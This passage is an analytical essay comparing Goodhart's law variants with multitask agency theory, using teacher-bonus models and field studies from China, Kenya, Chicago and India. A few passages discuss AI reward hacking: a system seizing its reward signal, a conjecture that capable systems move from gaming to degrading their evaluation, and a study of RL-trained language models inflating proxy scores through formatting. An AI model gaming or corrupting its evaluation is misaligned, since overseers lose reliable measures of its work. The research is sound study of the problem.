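Anyone who takes the winning score at face value will therefore tend to be disappointed. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in business decisions. The LessWrong essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* cites figures from a textbook by Russell and Norvig. If a manager chooses among three projects, each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the winning estimate will on average be about 0.85 too high. With 30 projects, it will be about 2 too high.

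The manager can be disappointed and still have chosen well. Since m/2 rises with m, the option with the highest proxy value also has the highest expected value, and Garrabrant advises anyone who faces only regressional Goodhart to choose it. The figures below are for the standard normal case.

| Options kept, by proxy | Correlation of goal and proxy among them | Their average goal | Average goal if selected on the goal itself |
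|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| Top one in a million | 0.19 | 3.50 | 4.95 |

Selecting on the proxy always gets less of the goal than selecting on the goal would, but selecting harder still helps. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, another LessWrong post, describes such a proxy as inefficient but not doomed, although this can change if the proxy's errors are prone to extreme values. The correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options falls as selection gets harder. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that in the normal case it falls to zero, but extremely slowly.

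The choice does get worse if some estimates are noisier than others and the principal ignores this. Suppose true values are standard normal. Option A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and option B scores 4 with an error variance of 3. The expected true value is 1.5 for A and 1 for B, so A is the better choice despite its lower score.

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with prior beliefs about how good the options are likely to be, and then choosing by the corrected estimates. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, give the same answer to regressional Goodhart. A Bayesian estimate allows for the noise, so it removes the predictable disappointment. It doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice, because it contains no new information about the options, but Demski and Garrabrant describe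 a case where it does. Let the goal y be standard normal, and let the proxy x be y plus or minus 10 with equal odds. A proxy value of 9 then almost certainly means that y is −1, because the alternative is a y of 19, and a proxy value of −8 almost certainly means that y is 2. Someone who picks the option with the higher proxy value therefore gets the worse one. A Bayesian would recover y almost exactly and pick the better one.

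Demski and Garrabrant add two reservations. The Bayesian calculation is often too hard to carry out, and it is trustworthy only if the prior allows for the truth. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski withdrew his claim that Bayesian reasoning fully beats even regressional Goodhart. He pointed out that a Bayesian with a wrong prior can keep making estimates that are systematically too high. For example, if the manager thinks the error variance is 1 when it is really 3, he will halve each estimate when he should divide it by four. Demski thinks calibration is a better safeguard. Estimates are calibrated when past results show no systematic way to correct them up or down. A manager who has seen a hundred projects fall short could calibrate his estimates without a prior.

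Manheim and Garrabrant say that an inexact proxy makes this effect unavoidable. Some gap between proxy and goal is unavoidable, but its direction is predictable only because they assume the noise is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, work out the case in which error and goal are normally distributed and correlated. If the error tends to be strongly negative when the goal is high, the expected goal can exceed the proxy. Self-assessments might be like this, if experts underrate themselves and beginners overrate themselves. An employer who hired the person with the highest self-rating could then expect someone better than the rating suggested.

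### Extremal Goodhart

Selecting hard on a proxy can take the principal outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. Height helps ordinary people at basketball, but Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant divide such cases into model insufficiency and change of regime.

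In model insufficiency, the principal uses a formula that is wrong everywhere, though only slightly wrong where the data lie. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" writes this as M = G(s) + G′(s), where G′ is best read as an error that stays small in the observed range. Suppose pupils who do h hours of homework a week learn h − h²/20 units, and all the data come from pupils who do two hours or less. The straight line M = h fits these pupils well, with an error of at most 0.2. But a school that trusted the line might set 20 hours, expecting 20 units of learning, and the pupils would learn nothing. More precise data from the same pupils could have revealed the curve, because the same true formula holds at 2 hours and at 20.

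Data from the observed range cannot reveal a change of regime, because the relationship itself changes beyond some point a:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a.

Manheim and Garrabrant mention a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Its readings then understate the damage, even if they matched the damage well in calmer weather.

Their equation doesn't describe a collapse well, though. If x and y are constants, the goal rises one for one with the proxy on both sides of the boundary a. With a = 10, x = 0 and y = −5, the goal drops from 10 to 5 at the boundary but is back to 10 when the proxy reaches 15, and selecting even harder leaves the principal better off than before the drop. The harm can last only if the slope changes too.

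Garrabrant's original post has a better mathematical example. A proxy and a goal follow a correlated normal distribution, except that points beyond a certain distance from the centre are ruled out as infeasible. With a correlation of 0.8 and a limit of 5, the expected goal is roughly 0.8 times the proxy until the proxy reaches about 3.9 and the goal about 3.1. Beyond that, the boundary limits the goal to lower values as the proxy rises. At a proxy of 4.8 the goal can be at most 1.4, and at 5 it must be zero. Points this far out are so rare that they barely affect the overall correlation.

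This rarity makes extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and note that weak optimisation may give no sign of trouble. In principle a Bayesian correction would work here too, but the prior would have to be right about situations that nobody has observed, and the options that rank highest are the ones that score best under that same prior. Demski's calibration doesn't help much either, because extreme values come up too rarely for anyone to learn from past mistakes.

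### Causal Goodhart

Garrabrant's example of causal Goodhart is someone who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. The plan fails because teams choose tall people, and playing does not make them taller. Garrabrant distinguishes causal Goodhart from the other variants by whether the problem goes away when the principal only selects cases with a high proxy value and does nothing to produce that value. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases of causal Goodhart by where the principal intervenes.

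**Shared cause.** The principal sets a variable, X, that affects both the proxy and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, pupils take two tests whose results correlate, partly because both depend on general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains everyone in that skill, the remaining differences between pupils have other sources, so the correlation is likely to fall. Suppose each result is X plus independent noise, and X and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The correlation is then ½ while X varies between pupils, and zero once the teacher has brought them all to the same X. If that X is high, both results have still gone up. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the outcome need not be worse than before, and warn only that pushing further on the proxy may achieve less.

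In the **intermediary** variant, the goal affects X, which affects the proxy, and the principal sets X. Garrabrant tentatively suggests the example of a person who avoids doctors because hearing nothing about his health is usually a sign that he is healthy. His health determines what a doctor would find, which determines what he hears. Avoiding doctors ensures that he hears nothing, but it doesn't change his health.

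In **metric manipulation**, the principal sets the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. This doesn't affect the goal, but the grades no longer measure what the pupils have learned.

A mistake about causes leads to causal Goodhart only when someone intervenes. If a coach doesn't realise that thick-soled shoes add to measured height, he just has a noisier measure, which is regressional Goodhart again. The problem becomes causal if he hands out the shoes.

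Manheim and Garrabrant are less clear about whether causal Goodhart requires a mistake. They first say that it needs no uncertainty or misunderstanding, and give the example of an operator who builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. Later they attribute causal effects to a mistaken or missing understanding of causes, or to a lack of foresight. The two accounts can be reconciled, since the operator may understand wind well but forget to include his own windmills in the forecast. But an operator who did include them would not be surprised, so the harm seems to require some kind of oversight, even if the change in the relationship does not.

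### Adversarial Goodhart

Other people may have their own reasons for changing the proxy's value. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the agent already has a conflicting goal from cases where the principal creates the problem by offering an incentive.

The first kind is adversarial misalignment, in which the agent knows which proxy the principal will select on and acts beforehand. Garrabrant's example of aspiring professional basketball players who might lie about their height fits this description, because the players wanted a place on the team before anyone chose height as the test.

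The second kind takes its name from a story about colonial India, which may not be true. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras in order to kill them and collect it. In a cobra effect the principal adds the proxy to what the agent wants:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + M_R,

where M_R is the principal's proxy. In a normal cobra effect, the agent then finds some other cause of the proxy that the principal had overlooked, such as breeding, and uses it. In a non-causal cobra effect the agent only selects. A school that earns a bonus for high scores could admit children who already test well, for instance, and the average would go up without any change in the teaching.

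Manheim and Garrabrant name one case of adversarial misalignment after Campbell's law and give it a small model of its own:

M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A·X.

G_R is the principal's goal, and X is the error in M_R, the principal's proxy for that goal. G_A is the agent's goal, and M_A is the measure that the agent selects on after seeing the principal's choice. M_A can be high when G_A and X are both strongly positive or both strongly negative. When the principal later selects for a high M_R, it is more likely to keep states with a positive X. Among the states that the agent favoured, those with a positive X also have a positive G_A, so the principal's selection now serves the agent.

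Manheim and Garrabrant claim that if X is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the correlation between G_A and M_A is zero before the principal selects and positive afterwards. They don't specify how X relates to G_A. If the two are independent, then

Cov(G_A, M_A) = E[G_A²X] − E[G_A]·E[G_A·X] = μ·Var(G_A).

If G_A varies, this is zero only if μ is zero. With μ and σ both equal to 1 and a G_A that averages zero, the correlation is 0.71 before any selection. An easy fix is to make G_R, G_A and X independent standard normals, so that μ is zero. If the principal then keeps the top 1% of states by M_R, the correlation between G_A and M_A rises from zero to about 0.93, so the mechanism works as intended.

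### Problems with the taxonomy

Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell and others originally discussed, because nobody had set those ideas out formally. The mismatch is large for "Campbell's law", which they apply to agents whom the principal has offered nothing. In Campbell's own example, contractors in Texarkana taught the answers to a test because their pay depended on the scores, which is a cobra effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy.

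The four variants are also defined by different criteria. Regressional and extremal Goodhart are defined by statistics, causal Goodhart by causes, and adversarial Goodhart by who does the damage. The adversary does that damage through the other three variants. A teacher who changes grades is engaged in metric manipulation if she is the principal and adversarial Goodhart if she is the agent. Demski and Garrabrant have similar difficulty classifying an AI system that seizes control of its own reward signal, which they suggest might be extremal, causal or a fifth type.

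They also propose that the variants tend to appear in a fixed order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. They offer this order only as a rough guide, and part of their reasoning is that an adversary has reason to hide until it can succeed. The order seems doubtful for human agents, since a player can lie about his height the first time a coach asks.

A more serious problem is the definition of a Goodhart effect as a collapse in a statistical relationship. The earlier cases of the 2.1 degree and the three weeks of test preparation showed that such a collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for proxy failure.

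The taxonomy also doesn't measure how large the loss is. Majka and El-Mhamdi offer a rough measure by asking what happens to the expected goal as selection on the proxy becomes extreme. They call the effect benign if the goal reaches its maximum even though the correlation vanishes, weak if the goal stays below some bound lower than its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. By this standard, the normal case of regressional Goodhart is benign. However, the grades describe only the limit of extreme selection, and a principal choosing a threshold would need to know what happens well before that limit.

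The formulas also leave out costs, so they can't be used to work out the best reward. The formula for the cobra effect adds M_R to the agent's goal with a fixed weight of 1, where an economist would write α and ask how large it should be. It doesn't include the relative costs of breeding and hunting cobras, so it can't show whether a smaller bounty would have led people to hunt.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth discusses a model that does include costs. In one example, happiness x and beauty y matter equally, so the goal is x + y, but the proxy counts only happiness. Neither can be negative, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. Maximising the proxy gives about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, while the best attainable total is about 6.64. A world that starts with 3 of each therefore drops from 6 to 4.25, but a world that starts with 2 of each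 gains slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The proxy, the goal and the final state are the same in both worlds, so only the starting point determines whether maximising the proxy does harm.

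## Where do the two frameworks predict different things?

Three of the four variants of Goodhart's law (regressional, causal and adversarial) have at least a partial counterpart in the multitask agency model. Extremal Goodhart has none, because of the model's assumptions about what the principal knows.

### The variants in the model's terms

The noise that causes regressional Goodhart appears in the model as ε, but it never misleads the school authority. The authority knows the teacher's costs, so before seeing any scores it can work out from the bonus rate how much she will drill. It ties pay to the score only to get her to drill. Noise costs the authority money only through the premium it pays a teacher who dislikes risk. By contrast, a basketball coach with a faulty tape measure picks some of the wrong players regardless of anyone's attitude to risk.

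Metric manipulation, one of the three kinds of causal Goodhart, is simply another task in the model, one that raises the signal and does nothing for the benefit. Holmström and Milgrom don't work out their remark that wasteful manipulation can lead to the same incentives as noise, but the algebra is short. Let the score be x = t + s, where t is real work and s is inflation, and let inflation cost the teacher s²/2k, so that a larger k makes cheating cheaper. There is no noise. She inflates the score until the marginal cost, s/k, equals α. Hence s = kα, and she wastes ½kα² in doing so. The authority can recover what it pays for the fake points through a lower base salary, so the surplus is

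B(t) − C(t) − ½kα².

This is the earlier formula with k in place of rσ². Two employers could therefore offer the same weak bonus, one because its figures are noisy and the other because its staff inflate them. An audit would reveal the difference, because inflated scores exceed the real work by kα on average, while random errors average zero.

Causal Goodhart also covers mistakes, such as taking up basketball to grow taller. Multitask agency theory has no counterpart to these mistakes, because the principal in its model knows what each action does.

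Adversarial Goodhart is closest to the core of the multitask model. In the cobra effect, the principal adds the proxy to the agent's old goal. The teacher's payoff has the same form even if she isn't hostile, with −C(t) as the old goal and α as the weight on the proxy. Holmström and Milgrom point out that if B equaled −C, the principal and the agent would want the same thing, and a fixed wage would produce the best possible outcome.

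The multitask model does not cover an agent who attacks the measurement system, because it treats μ and Σ as fixed. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI and conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would switch from gaming its evaluation (the Goodhart regime) to degrading it (the Campbell regime). Their formal analysis of this switch is only partial.

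Extremal Goodhart is missing from the multitask model because the authority in the model chooses the best α, which requires knowing B, C and μ even at bonuses that nobody has ever paid. The authority may be disappointed by what is achievable, but it can always predict how teachers will respond. Real principals do get surprised, as in the American job-training programme that Courty and Marschke (2003) describe in *Making Government Accountable*. Local managers learned to game the performance measures. When the federal agency in charge learned about the gaming, it revised the measures, which could lead to new gaming. A principal who knew μ would have foreseen the original gaming.

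### Five cases that separate the frameworks

| Case | Multitask agency model | Goodhart's law and its variants | Observation that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy has no noise | The goal can still suffer, and the best bonus can still be zero | Selection on the proxy works better as noise falls | Whether a more accurate test leads to better or worse teaching |
| The measured task makes the unmeasured one easier | A bonus raises both | Campbell's law suggests harm; the four variants give no prediction | Whether extra drill ordered by timetable raises or lowers discussion, and whether a bonus then does the same |
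| The proxy tracks what it always did, but the goal suffers | Expected when tasks compete strongly enough | Not a Goodhart effect, if that requires a collapse | Whether the average level of the goal falls while its correlation with the proxy holds |
| Optimisation enters unfamiliar territory | No prediction, because the principal knows every function | The proxy may fail, at an unspecified point | Whether results under weak incentives forecast results under strong ones |
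| The principal selects among fixed options | No prediction, because there is no agent | Regressional and extremal failure | Whether individuals change or only the mix of individuals does |

### A perfectly accurate proxy

Suppose the authority replaces a short test of basic skills with one so long that luck averages out. Holmström and Milgrom note that a principal can obtain any desired level of an activity it measures without error, without exposing the agent to risk. The authority could then get exactly as much drill as it wanted, but it would have no more control over discussion than before. If drill displaces discussion of equal value, the best bonus is still zero.

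A more accurate test can even reduce the benefit if the authority overlooks discussion. In the earlier example, with tasks that compete (θ = ½), an authority using the one-task formula sets the bonus α at ½ when the test is noisy and at 1 when it is perfect. The larger bonus doubles the loss of discussion, leaving none. If discussion is worth three times as much as drill, the benefit falls from 2.33 with the noisy test to 2 with the perfect one.

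Regressional Goodhart makes the opposite prediction, that a principal choosing among fixed options will normally choose better when the measure is less noisy. A noiseless test of basic skills would still measure education inexactly, but it would remove the part of the gap between scores and education that comes from luck. In the regressional model, removing that noise does not make the options themselves worse.

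A trial could separate the two accounts by giving some districts a longer, more accurate test at the same bonus rate and letting others reset the bonus as well. In the first group, the agency model predicts no change in teaching, because the teacher's condition αᵢ = Cᵢ doesn't contain σ². The second group would probably raise the bonus, and discussion would then fall. If children learned less after their test became more accurate, selection for noise would be a poor explanation.

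### An unmeasured task that benefits

In the agency model, a bonus for drill increases both drill and discussion when drill makes discussion easier for the teacher. Campbell's law suggests that corruption increases as officials rely more on the scores, however the two tasks interact. The four variants of Goodhart's law don't include this interaction. A shared cause can raise both the proxy and the goal, but the authority can't predict from that whether a bonus will lead the teacher to do more discussion or less.

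The response to a bonus depends only on whether work on one activity makes the other easier or harder for the teacher, so two schools could teach the same syllabus to similar children and still respond in opposite ways. A teacher might prepare both activities from the same book at one school, but have to prepare them separately in the same free period at the other.

An authority can check this before paying any bonuses by ordering an extra half-hour of drill each week and sending observers to see how discussion changes. In the model, each extra unit of drill changes discussion by −C₁₂/C₂₂, whether the teacher does the drill for money or because the timetable requires it. The trial should therefore predict both the direction and the size of the bonus's side effect, unless teachers cut discussion in protest at the order.

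Wang and Huang prove that an optimised AI system will generally put less effort into the unevaluated aspects of quality than its designers would want, and they call this inevitable. Their proof, however, gives the system a fixed total of effort, so it can't respond to a reward by working more. If effort on an unevaluated aspect didn't fall, effort on the others would have to rise, and the total would exceed that limit. Their model also assumes that effort on one aspect never makes another easier. Because these assumptions force the aspects to compete, the result doesn't rule out an unmeasured task benefiting where they don't hold.

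In their proof about the builder, Holmström and Milgrom make the related assumption that his cost depends only on his total attention. They list this as a caveat because it makes all tasks equal substitutes and rules out complements. So neither result shows what a bonus does when one task helps another.

### A measure that holds while the goal suffers

In the agency model, x = t₁ + ε at every α, so the test measures drill as well after the bonus as before. The test's relationship with the goal could still collapse, which is what Manheim and Garrabrant mean by a Goodhart effect.

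Extending the earlier example from one teacher to many shows when this happens. Drill and discussion compete as before, and discussion is worth three times as much as drill. Suppose first that teachers differ only in how much they enjoy their work, so that some do more of everything. A bonus of α = ½ then raises every teacher's drill by 0.67 and lowers her discussion by 0.33. Every teacher contributes 0.33 less to the goal, but because they all shift by the same amount, the correlation between scores and the goal stays the same.

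Suppose teachers also differ in how strongly they respond to money, so that there are four equally common types, with enjoyment of work at 0.8 or 1.2 times the average and response to money at 0.5 or 1.5 times the average. Without noise, the correlation between scores and the goal is 1 on a fixed wage and about 0.08 with the bonus, because the teachers whose scores rise most are now those who have cut discussion most. The average loss is still 0.33, as in the other group of teachers, but an official who looked only at correlations would think the bonus had done severe harm in this group and none in the other.

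A correlation can also fall while performance on the goal improves. If discussion is worth only as much as drill, the bonus raises the average benefit from the same four types of teacher but lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.81.

Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, turned this sort of change into a statistical test that compares the association between a measure and the organisation's true goal before and after the organisation starts using the measure for incentives. An earlier version, *A General Test of Gaming* (2004), took a fall in correlation as a sign of gaming. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, set out the later, more careful rule. Under that rule, a fall in correlation shows that the measure is distorted, while a fall in covariance, which also reflects how widely the two quantities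 vary, shows gaming if overall incentives haven't weakened.

The examples with four types of teacher fit this rule. When discussion is worth three times as much as drill, the covariance between scores and the goal falls from 0.071 to 0.016. When the two are equally valuable, it rises from 0.036 to 0.091, even though the correlation falls. But the test would not detect the change in the group of teachers who all shifted by the same amount, because neither the correlation nor the covariance changes there.

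The agency model can predict a Goodhart-style collapse in the correlation between the measure and the goal, but only if agents respond differently from one another. A fall in the goal's average with no change in that correlation would favour the agency model over a law that predicts collapse. To detect this, researchers need an independent assessment of the goal that doesn't affect anyone's pay, such as marking a sample of essays from before and after the bonus.

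A positive result also does not show that the principal should drop the measure. Sloof and van Praag applied the test to Economic Value Added, a measure of company profit after a charge for the capital employed, and found it distorted, but they caution that it may still be less distorted than most alternatives. Similarly, the bonus that lowers the correlation to 0.81 still leaves the children better taught.

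### Unfamiliar territory

The frameworks differ here mostly over what the principal knows. Suppose drill and discussion are each useless without the other, with B = √(t₁t₂), and the teacher's costs are as before with θ = ½. As α increases, average scores rise throughout, but the benefit rises from 0.67 on a fixed wage to 0.71 at α = ¼, falls back to 0.67 at α = ½ and reaches zero at α = 1, where the teacher has given up discussion altogether.

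An authority that knows these functions will set α below ¼, since drill and risk also have costs. Another authority might have tried only α = 0 and α = 0.2 and drawn a straight line through the two results. It would expect a benefit of about 0.86 at α = 1 but get none. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of extremal Goodhart "model insufficiency". The first authority avoids this mistake because it knows the curve and chooses a small bonus.

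The formalism can also produce a sudden change in behavior. Suppose that fear and shame keep a teacher from forging a first answer on a test until the reward for a forged answer exceeds some amount c. Once it does, she may forge many. A pilot scheme with small bonuses would reveal no forgery, however many teachers took part. Holmström and Milgrom's mathematics can handle this kind of threshold, but the authority in their model would know c in advance.

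Extremal Goodhart is therefore more useful to a principal who doesn't know the functions, although it doesn't predict where the proxy will start to fail. The principal can check whether he knows them well enough by using results under weak incentives to forecast results under stronger ones. If the forecasts hold, he knows enough for the agency model to be useful, and if they fail, he can re-estimate the costs using the new behaviour. If it turns out that teachers followed αᵢ = Cᵢ all along, the model described them correctly and the authority had the wrong functions.

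### Selection without an agent

A coach who picks players by height from a fixed list gives nobody an incentive. The agency model predicts nothing in this case because no one is choosing how much effort to make, but the Goodhart literature does make predictions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang start from the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, M − G, for each option, with no agent responding to the measure. As Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise that line of work, whether Goodhart's law holds depends on how thick the tail of the discrepancy is relative to the tail of the goal, where a thicker tail means that extreme values are more common. The agency model does not make this distinction because it assumes normal noise.

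In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared selecting answers by a proxy with training a model to respond to it. They scored small language models with a reward model as the proxy and used two larger reward models to stand in for true quality. In one arm, they drew 256 answers to each prompt from an unchanged model and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In the other, they used reinforcement learning, which changes the model's behaviour in response to the proxy. They then stripped out formatting, such as bullet points, and rescored the answers to see how much of the unearned proxy score came from formatting.

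When the model and proxy both came from the Qwen family, formatting accounted for 35% of the unearned score by the end of training, but none of it under selection. This fits the idea that some failures appear only when behaviour can change. However, 35% was the largest share among the four trained combinations of model and proxy, and the share was at most 4% with the other proxy. Training may also have moved the model further from its starting point than selection could, so stronger optimisation might explain part of the difference.

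Selection and response are harder to separate in a profession or a market. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) adapts the multitask model to a system of competitors. Each competitor's effort has a direction, which determines how much it adds to the goal and to the proxy. That direction can come from individual choice, as in the usual model, or from cultural evolution. A school system could thus drift towards drill because teachers respond to a bonus, or because those who already liked to drill are the ones who stay. Researchers can distinguish the two by following the same teachers over time to see whether they change how they teach or only the composition of the staff changes.

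A principal can also select a measure rather than a person. Sloof and van Praag point out that a firm may adopt Economic Value Added just when its correlation with the firm's value is temporarily high. The correlation would fall afterwards even if no manager reacted. To allow for this, they compared firms that adopted the measure with similar firms that did not. Goodhart's original observation about money had no such control group.

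### Was Goodhart's law ever meant to predict this much?

A defender of Goodhart's law could call the comparison unfair because the law is only a warning and shouldn't be expected to predict which proxies will fail. Goodhart made it as a humorous remark about monetary policy, and Majka and El-Mhamdi observe that it remained unformalised in Hoskin's and Strathern's versions.

That is a reasonable defence of the remark, but people often use the law to support stronger claims. "Inevitable corruption" is in the title of *Proxyeconomics*, and Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable. Anyone who treats the law only as a warning can't also cite it to explain a particular failure or to prove that a particular bonus will backfire. A bonus might not backfire for the teacher whose drill makes discussion easier.

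*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines "Goodharting" as cases where optimising the proxy first improves behaviour and then, past some threshold, makes it worse. Under this definition, a training run can count as evidence against the law. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, true quality peaked at step 370 of 600 and then did not decline significantly, while the proxy score kept rising. They credit the lack of decline to a penalty that kept the model from drifting too far. About 39% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in quality, so the proxy had stopped working well, but this was not Goodharting in the 2023 sense.

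The agency model is open to a similar complaint. If a bonus reduces discussion, the model's defenders can say that the tasks compete, and if it increases discussion, they can say that the tasks help each other. The model rules out a result only if someone estimates the interaction before the bonus is introduced, for instance by adding drill to the timetable and observing whether discussion rises or falls. If the bonus then moved discussion in the other direction, that would count against the model.

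## Do studies of workers and teachers bear out the model's own predictions?

The multitask agency model and Campbell's law both imply that people will game measures, so evidence of gaming does not favor either one. The more useful studies test whether a bonus for one task reduces or increases effort on another, and whether employers offer weaker incentives in jobs where other duties are hard to measure.

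### Quantity and quality in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports a field experiment that gives the clearest evidence that workers shift effort between tasks. Between 2009 and 2012, the researchers studied 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China, who packed alarms, assembled clock modules or did similar simple jobs. Managers recorded how many units each worker finished, but they inspected at most 5% of the units for faults and did not record who had made the faulty ones, so a worker could let quality slip without it being traced to her. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and noted its maker.

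After a baseline round, each worker spent one round with a bonus and one without, in random order. The researchers set an hourly target about 24% above average baseline output and paid a bonus for every unit above it. The bonus came to roughly 40% of base pay. In the round without a bonus, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the money from that of the attention.

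Hourly output rose by 25.6% over the baseline with the bonus and by 9.4% with the letter alone. The defect rate, the share of possible mistakes that workers made, averaged 0.9% in the baseline round, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. Hong and colleagues estimate from regressions comparing each worker with herself that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72% relative to the letter.

That percentage needs some caution because about a quarter of the hours had no defects, and zero has no logarithm. The researchers therefore added 0.0000001 to every defect rate before taking logs, which makes a change from no defects to a rate of 1% count as an enormous increase. If the bonus had caused only that change, in one hour out of twenty, the regression would have shown a rise of about 58%, although the average defect rate would have risen by only 0.05 percentage points. Hong and colleagues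 report that the size of the added number does not affect their results, and that the results are qualitatively the same without logs. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but the raw averages are a better guide to its size. The raw gap between the bonus and letter rounds is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The economist Peter Klein (2013), in *Field Experiment in Multitasking*, wrote that the experiment "finds what you'd expect", and compared the workers to professors who neglect their teaching because publications are easier to count. Campbell's law also predicts the extra defects, but it gives no reason to expect the difference between workers on hourly wages and workers on piece rates.

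| | Hourly wage | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the bonus, against baseline | +50.1% | +4.9% |
| Output with the letter, against baseline | +21.1% | +1.2% (not significant) |
| Change in defect rate with the bonus | +97.0% | Not significant |

Hong and colleagues reported the same result in the version they published in 2018. Workers gave up quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only for those on a flat wage. One plausible reason is that piece-rate workers were already working near their limit, so a further bonus could change little.

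The difference fits the agency model only with an extra assumption. Hong and colleagues predict a weaker response from piece-rate workers by assuming that the marginal cost of quantity rises at an increasing rate. In the earlier teacher example, the marginal cost of drill rises at a constant rate, so a given bonus adds as much drill for a teacher who already earns a bonus as for one on a fixed wage. Base pay was also not randomly assigned, because each factory had chosen its pay scheme to suit its main products, and tasks differed between factories. Hong and colleagues argue that the workers were comparable because the jobs needed little training, which is reasonable but leaves some doubt.

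The experiment found effort substitution but probably not proxy failure. Hong and colleagues note that output net of defects still rose. If each unit can have only one defect, the raw averages imply that a defect would have to cost the firm roughly 25 times what a good unit is worth to cancel the value of the extra output, ignoring the cost of the bonus. A faulty alarm might well cost that much if a customer relied on it, but a badly packed wall clock would not. The researchers did not study whether the scheme was profitable.

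The letter round also gives a rough check on whether quantity and quality compete. In the model, extra effort on quantity makes quality harder to provide, whatever prompted the effort. Yet the letter raised output, and the regressions show no increase in defects. The letter may have made workers keener to do everything well, which would hide the competition. Or workers may neglect quality only when money is at stake, which a cost function alone cannot represent. However, the raw averages show more defects with the letter than at baseline. Hong and colleagues assumed that the two kinds of effort compete, and the experiment supports that assumption without measuring how strongly the two compete.

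### When the employer can see the quality

Earlier studies had mostly found little or no loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues think this is because someone could usually observe quality. In 2012, two of these researchers, Tanjim Hossain and John List, reported an experiment at one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe. They found no sign that a bonus for quantity reduced quality. In a well-known study of an American company that paid its workers for each car windscreen they installed, the installers had to replace any defective ones at their own expense, so they had a financial reason to do the work well even without a bonus for quality.

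A study of academic referees comes close to a controlled comparison. Hong and colleagues describe how Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor paid referees for the *Journal of Public Economics* to submit their reports before the deadline. The referees worked faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter. Campbell's law gives no reason to expect that the same people, under the same bonus, would cut back only on the work that nobody could connect to them.

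This explanation narrows the agency model's prediction. An employee who expects to keep her job has a reason to maintain any quality her manager can see, even if her contract does not mention it. The model leaves this reason out because it describes a single encounter. Its prediction therefore applies best to work that nobody can trace to the person who did it, and Hong and colleagues deliberately chose such work. Their bonus also lasted only about a day, and they thought workers probably saw it as a one-off opportunity. The experiment shows that effort substitution happens under conditions that favour it, but not how large the effect is in an ordinary job.

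### Teachers in Kenya, Chicago and India

*Teacher Incentives* (2010), by Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, reports a randomised trial in 100 rural Kenyan primary schools. In half the schools, teachers could win prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if their pupils did well in government exams. Scores rose on those exams but not on exams that carried no reward. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions but did not come to school more often or set more homework.

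This looks like distortion without effort substitution. Teachers added something that raised the proxy but did little for wider learning, like the teacher in the earlier example who practises exam formats in her free afternoons. Hong and colleagues describe both the Kenyan trial and a later Indian one as having no adverse effects on unrewarded measures. This is accurate, but generous to the Kenyan scheme, whose gains did not carry over to another exam.

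Brian Jacob found more harm in Chicago, where the school district attached serious consequences to reading and maths scores in 1996–97. His *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) reports that scores rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state exam, and teachers shifted effort away from science and social studies. Schools also placed more children in special education and made more of them repeat a year. Chicago introduced the policy everywhere at once, so Jacob had no randomised control group, and the district used the threat of sanctions rather than a bonus. Even so, the neglect of science and social studies is what the agency model predicts for competing tasks, and the other effects are consistent with Campbell's law.

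The Indian trial had a very different outcome. In *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman compared 200 government-run primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, where teachers could earn bonuses, with 100 where they could not. The bonuses averaged about 3% of annual pay and depended on pupils' gains in maths and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which did not count towards the bonuses.

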